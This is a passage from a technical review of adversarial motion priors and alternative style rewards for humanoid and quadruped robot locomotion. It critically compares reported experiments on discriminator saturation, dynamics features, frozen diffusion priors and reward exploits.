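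The system of Mo and colleagues weights motion clips by situation, so nobody has to sort them. For example, a humanoid that should reach a distant target needs running clips more than walking clips, and one with the target behind it needs turning clips first. The system identifies movements that earned more reward than the critic expected, learns which movements suit which situations, and gives more weight to clips that resemble them. In simulation, this raised the task return on all five tasks they tried. The policy also needed less experience than with ordinary AMP on four of the tasks, and about as much on the fifth.

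### A prior that works against the task

Vollenweider and colleagues initially rewarded their robot for a level body as soon as it received the command to sit down, but the robot hurried and lost the gentle style of the reversed recording. They then switched off the task reward for a fixed time after the command so the robot could sit down at its own speed.

Wu and colleagues trained a pair of humanoid legs in five gaits, using the AMP style reward for walking, goose-stepping and stair climbing but switching it off for running and jumping. They reasoned that the first three gaits are regular and need only moderate joint movement, which the recordings cover well, whereas running and jumping need larger and more forceful movements, and a discriminator would penalise the robot for going beyond the recordings.

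This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that selective AMP outperformed a policy that used AMP for all five gaits, but they present no results for such a policy. They compare the training curves of goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, which are different tasks with different rewards. They predict, but do not show, that AMP would have turned running into something like a fast walk. The estimated success rates also show no pattern. They are 95%, 97% and 85% for the three gaits with AMP, and 96% for running and 83% for jumping without it.

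It is also unclear how much AMP contributed to the gaits that used it. Goose-stepping has hand-written terms for straight legs, lifted calves and kicking feet, with weights of 12, 8 and 6. All five gaits also follow a prescribed joint trajectory. For walking, the printed coefficients let the style reward add at most 0.06 per step, while the velocity term alone could add up to 4. But if the program multiplies the hand-written terms by the time step of 0.02 seconds, as many programs do, the velocity term would add at most 0.08, which is comparable to the style reward.

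Other robots have run fast with a motion prior. Huang and colleagues' sprinting humanoid and Escontrela and colleagues' cantering A1 both had recordings of fast movement. So whether a prior is suitable probably depends on whether the recordings contain the movement the task needs, rather than on whether the gait is dynamic. Switching the prior off is sensible when the recordings lack that movement. A milder option is to adjust the balance between style and task dynamically, as *DAMP* does.

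### A discriminator that wins too easily

An untrained robot moves so unlike the recordings that a discriminator can soon distinguish all of its movements from them. Once every movement scores −1 or less, the AMP formula returns zero reward for all of them, which gives PPO no basis for favouring better attempts.

The choice of formula for converting the discriminator's score into a reward helps a little. AMP's squared formula gives zero reward for scores of both −1.4 and −1.05, while the logarithmic formula of Vollenweider and colleagues gives 0.22 and 0.30, so the policy still gets more reward for improving. But no formula can help if the discriminator gives a good attempt and a bad one the same score.

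The gradient penalty does not guarantee a useful score either, because it acts only at the reference samples, not on movements far from them. *RoboStriker* (2026), a humanoid boxing system, uses the penalty on the grounds that discriminators "often suffer from mode collapse", but the penalty does not reward a policy for reproducing every style in the data.

Engineers can also slow the discriminator down. Vollenweider and colleagues found that the policy learned the style poorly if the discriminators trained too fast or too slowly relative to it. They used a fixed number of updates for each and suspect this was not the best choice.

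A more thorough remedy is to change how the program compares the policy's movements with the recorded ones. Suppose the recorded hip always swings at 2 radians per second. One policy keeps the hip still, and another swings it at 1.5. Neither policy's movements overlap with the recordings, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 0.69 for both. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. It is 2 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, which shows that the second is closer.

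Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, build a reward on this idea without a discriminator. In each round of training, the program:

1. pairs short stretches of the robot's motion with similar stretches of the recording, keeping the total distance between the pairs small
2. trains a network to give each stretch a score, using points along the path from the robot's motion to the paired recording
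3. converts the score $S$ into the reward

$$r = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{S - m}{q}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m$ is the median score in that round and $q$ is the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A movement with a median score earns 1, and one that is better by $q$ earns 1.46. Because the program recalculates $m$ and $q$ in every round, better attempts still stand out when all of them are far from the recording.

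The experiments compared this method, FMP, with AMP on a simulated G1, using a seven-second walking clip as the reference and no task reward. Episodes started from recorded poses in one set of runs and from a fixed standing pose in the other. The table also includes a simpler method that rewards closeness to an average of the matching recorded frames.

| Start of episodes | Reward | Forward speed | Leg movement, relative to the recording | Falls in 1,024 episodes |
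|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded poses | AMP | 0.478 m/s | 104% | 3 |
| Recorded poses | FMP | 0.727 m/s | 112% | 0 |
| Recorded poses | Averaged frames | 0.000 m/s | 3% | 3 |
| Fixed pose | AMP | 0.000 m/s | 3% | 0 |
| Fixed pose | FMP | 0.338 m/s | 75% | 129 |
| Fixed pose | Averaged frames | 0.000 m/s | 14% | 0 |

When started from the fixed pose, the robot trained with AMP learned to stand still for the whole ten seconds. The reward must have been at least somewhat informative, since the robot learned to balance. With FMP, the robot walked, but at less than half the speed it reached from recorded poses, and it fell in one out of eight episodes. With AMP, it walked only when started from recorded poses, which most AMP projects can do without extra resources.

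This is weak evidence that FMP is better in general. Zou and colleagues used one clip and one training run per method, only in simulation. They also do not attribute AMP's failure to saturation alone. Their AMP baseline had a gradient penalty but used a logarithmic loss, which the original AMP had replaced with squared errors to reduce saturation. A velocity reward would probably also have got the robot moving. The team has not yet compared FMP with other imitation methods based on the Wasserstein distance.

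### Poses without forces

A discriminator that receives only joint angles, speeds and foot positions has no direct information about how hard the feet push or how the body's momentum changes, both of which matter when someone shoves the robot. *ADP* (Adversarial Dynamics Priors; Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps AMP's training procedure but replaces the discriminator's input features with the velocity of the centre of mass, the angular momentum, the force under each foot and whether each foot is on the ground. The discriminator compares windows of eight time steps instead of single transitions.

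Ordinary motion recordings do not contain these forces, so the team computed reference motion by trajectory optimisation, using a model that treats the robot as one rigid body pushed by its feet. For the AMP baseline, they converted the same trajectories into joint movements.

The table shows how well a simulated G1 withstood sudden pushes from four directions, each changing its speed by 3 m/s. The last column gives the largest impulse that the robots withstood in at least 80% of trials.

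| Training | Survived | Recovery time | Velocity error | Push survived 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 5.5% | 10.52 s | 2.89 m/s | 49.5 N·s |
| ADP's features, without a discriminator | 14.1% | 9.73 s | 2.68 m/s | 66.0 N·s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 s | 1.30 m/s | 99.0 N·s |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 s | 0.84 m/s | 115.5 N·s |

Compared with AMP, ADP raised the tolerated push by 16.7% and cut the recovery time by 47.9%. The 16.7% is imprecise because the team tested pushes in steps of 16.5 N·s and the gain is exactly one step. It also conflicts with another result in the table. The AMP policy survived the 3 m/s push, an impulse of 99 N·s, in only 73.4% of trials, so its 80% threshold should be below 99 N·s. If the threshold were one step lower, the gain would be 40%.

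The average recovery time includes a fixed penalty for every fall. The penalty must be about 11 seconds, because the policy without a prior fell in nearly every trial and averaged 10.5 seconds. This implies that in trials without a fall, the AMP policy recovered in about 2.5 seconds and the ADP policy in about 1.7. ADP therefore cut recovery time in those trials by about a third, and the rest of the improvement in the average comes from fewer falls.

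When Lee and colleagues removed features one at a time, the contact forces turned out to matter least.

| Change to the discriminator's input | Survived |
|---|---|
| None | 91.4% |
| No contact forces | 82.0% |
| No angular momentum | 45.3% |
| No information on which feet are on the ground | 30.5% |
| Window of 1 step | 28.1% |
| Window of 4 steps | 49.2% |
| Window of 16 steps | 33.6% |

Most of these versions did worse than AMP. ADP's advantage therefore depends on the right window length and combination of features, and engineers would have to find both again for another robot. ADP's discriminator also receives the command and the current speed error, which are not among the inputs listed for the AMP baseline. Some of the improvement may come from these extra inputs rather than from the dynamics features.

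Lee and colleagues demonstrated recovery from hand pushes on the real G1 but did not measure it. ADP also does nothing to make the joints move naturally, so they suggest combining it with a prior on poses.

### Reference motion that the robot cannot copy

Retargeting can produce a movement that the robot cannot physically perform, such as a dog's jump scaled down to half size. The discriminator can then always distinguish the robot's motion from the reference. Even the best possible imitation gets a low style reward, so the policy may earn more total reward by neglecting style in favour of the task.

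Computed reference motion has similar faults. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result with 16-step windows partly to timing differences between their simplified model and the full robot. Little of such an error shows in a short window, so the discriminator can detect more of it in a long one.

One repair is to have a policy track the recordings in simulation first, then use the movements it manages to perform as reference motion for the discriminator. The tracking stage of *HuMBLE* produces movements that could be used this way, although Zhang and colleagues chose not to train a discriminator.

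Simple cleaning of the recordings also helps. *PRIOR* usually keeps only the second or third gait cycle from each recording, to leave out speeding up and slowing down, and smooths the joint angles to remove measurement noise. A discriminator trained on unsmoothed data could learn to recognise the noise and reward the policy for trembling.

A dataset of good recordings can also be badly balanced. If 90% of it is slow walking, the discriminator will score slow walking higher even when the robot should run. Mo and colleagues made their dataset severely imbalanced on purpose and report that weighting clips by relevance kept their method robust.

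### Satisfying the discriminator while moving badly

A style reward is harder to exploit for long than a hand-written reward, because the discriminator keeps learning to recognise the policy's movements. A lasting exploit therefore has to involve something that the discriminator's input features leave out.

In Peng and colleagues' work, a character held a fixed pose instead of rolling when its discriminator received no velocities. Missing inputs may also explain a less obvious failure in Lee and colleagues' push experiments. After a sideways push, the AMP policy returned to its commanded speed, but its body kept rocking by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds. With ADP, the tilt fell below 3 degrees within about 1.5 seconds. The features listed for the AMP baseline are joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of hands and feet, none of which directly shows the body's tilt. Adding the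 direction of gravity, which Vollenweider and colleagues gave their discriminators, might have corrected the rocking without any information about forces.

The humanoid's hard landings in *Learning to Walk in Costume* may have a similar cause. By contrast, the G1 that stood still in Zou and colleagues' experiment was probably stuck in a poor local optimum. It learned to walk with the same method when episodes started from recorded poses.

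None of these cases is as extreme as the A1 that moved by vibrating its feet. The small number of cases is weak evidence that exploits of the style reward are rare, because these teams did not set out to find them. A direct test would be to train with AMP and then measure everything the discriminator does not receive, such as impact forces, motor power and body tilt.

### Priors trained once and frozen

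AMP's style reward changes throughout training, which makes it hard to reuse for another task. Score-matching motion priors (SMP) avoid this by training a diffusion model on the recordings before policy training starts, then keeping it fixed. To score a movement, SMP adds random noise to it and uses the diffusion model to predict that noise. Because the model learned to do this on natural movement, its error is smaller when the robot moves naturally, and a smaller error gives a higher reward.

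*ExpertGen* (2026) lists the advantages: there is no adversarial training, the reward for a given behaviour does not drift, and policy training no longer needs the original recordings. The same prior can then be reused for many tasks.

Like AMP, a frozen prior treats all recordings as equally relevant. Mo and colleagues found that adapting the prior to the situation improved results on all five of their tasks, although the final gains were generally smaller than with AMP. A frozen prior also can't learn from the policy's mistakes as AMP's discriminator does, so if an unnatural movement happens to get a small prediction error, the policy can go on using it for the rest of training.

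Other frozen priors store skills instead of scoring movements. *MuGen* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used about an hour of human locomotion to train a codebook, a fixed list of short movement patterns that a policy can combine. The policy learns the codebook while it controls a simulated robot, so the stored patterns respect the robot's physical limits. In simulation, the robot could walk, run, crouch and turn without a reference by choosing patterns from the list. A real G1 tracked short stretches of straight and crouching walks. The training loss has several weights, including two for large and abrupt actions, so this approach also requires weight tuning.

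*Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) also compresses an expert's movements into a set of skills, partly to avoid mode collapse. However, one of its training objectives still uses a discriminator, and the method has not yet been tested on a real robot.

### Whether to keep the discriminator

*PRIOR* avoids adversarial training for three reasons: mode collapse, ambiguous rewards and sensitivity to settings. It predicts that all three will get worse on difficult terrain, where the robot has to depart from the recordings. Zhang and colleagues add that the results depend on the design of the discriminator and the scale of its reward. In the last stage of *HuMBLE*, the policy keeps practising the human recordings alongside the wider range of commands, which keeps the style from fading. With this policy, Atlas robots swing their arms, straighten their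 knees and roll from heel to toe.

The best experimental argument for a discriminator comes from Lee and colleagues. With the same features and reference data, the policy survived 91.4% of pushes with a discriminator and 14.1% with a reward for closeness to the reference. However, that reward was crude because it measured the distance to the average of each recorded motion. Averaged over a gait cycle, each foot appears to carry about half of the robot's weight all the time, which describes standing better than walking. Zou and colleagues found the same weakness in their averaged frames, which lost about 90% of the legs' speed because forward and backward swings cancelled out. Lee and colleagues' result therefore shows that a discriminator is much better than a simple average, but not that it is better than SMP or *HuMBLE*.

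Researchers also have practical reasons to keep AMP. It worked on the A1 with 4.5 seconds of dog recordings and in Lu and colleagues' work on the G1 with three clips, whereas *HuMBLE* uses about three hours of human motion and several training stages. Two of the methods that still use a discriminator, *Humanoid Dodgeball* and *DAMP*, date from October 2026.

No one has yet settled the question with a direct comparison on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues compared *HuMBLE* with a policy trained without human data and with Boston Dynamics' model-based controller. They are releasing their recordings, so another team could train AMP on the same data and compare it with *HuMBLE* on the same robot.
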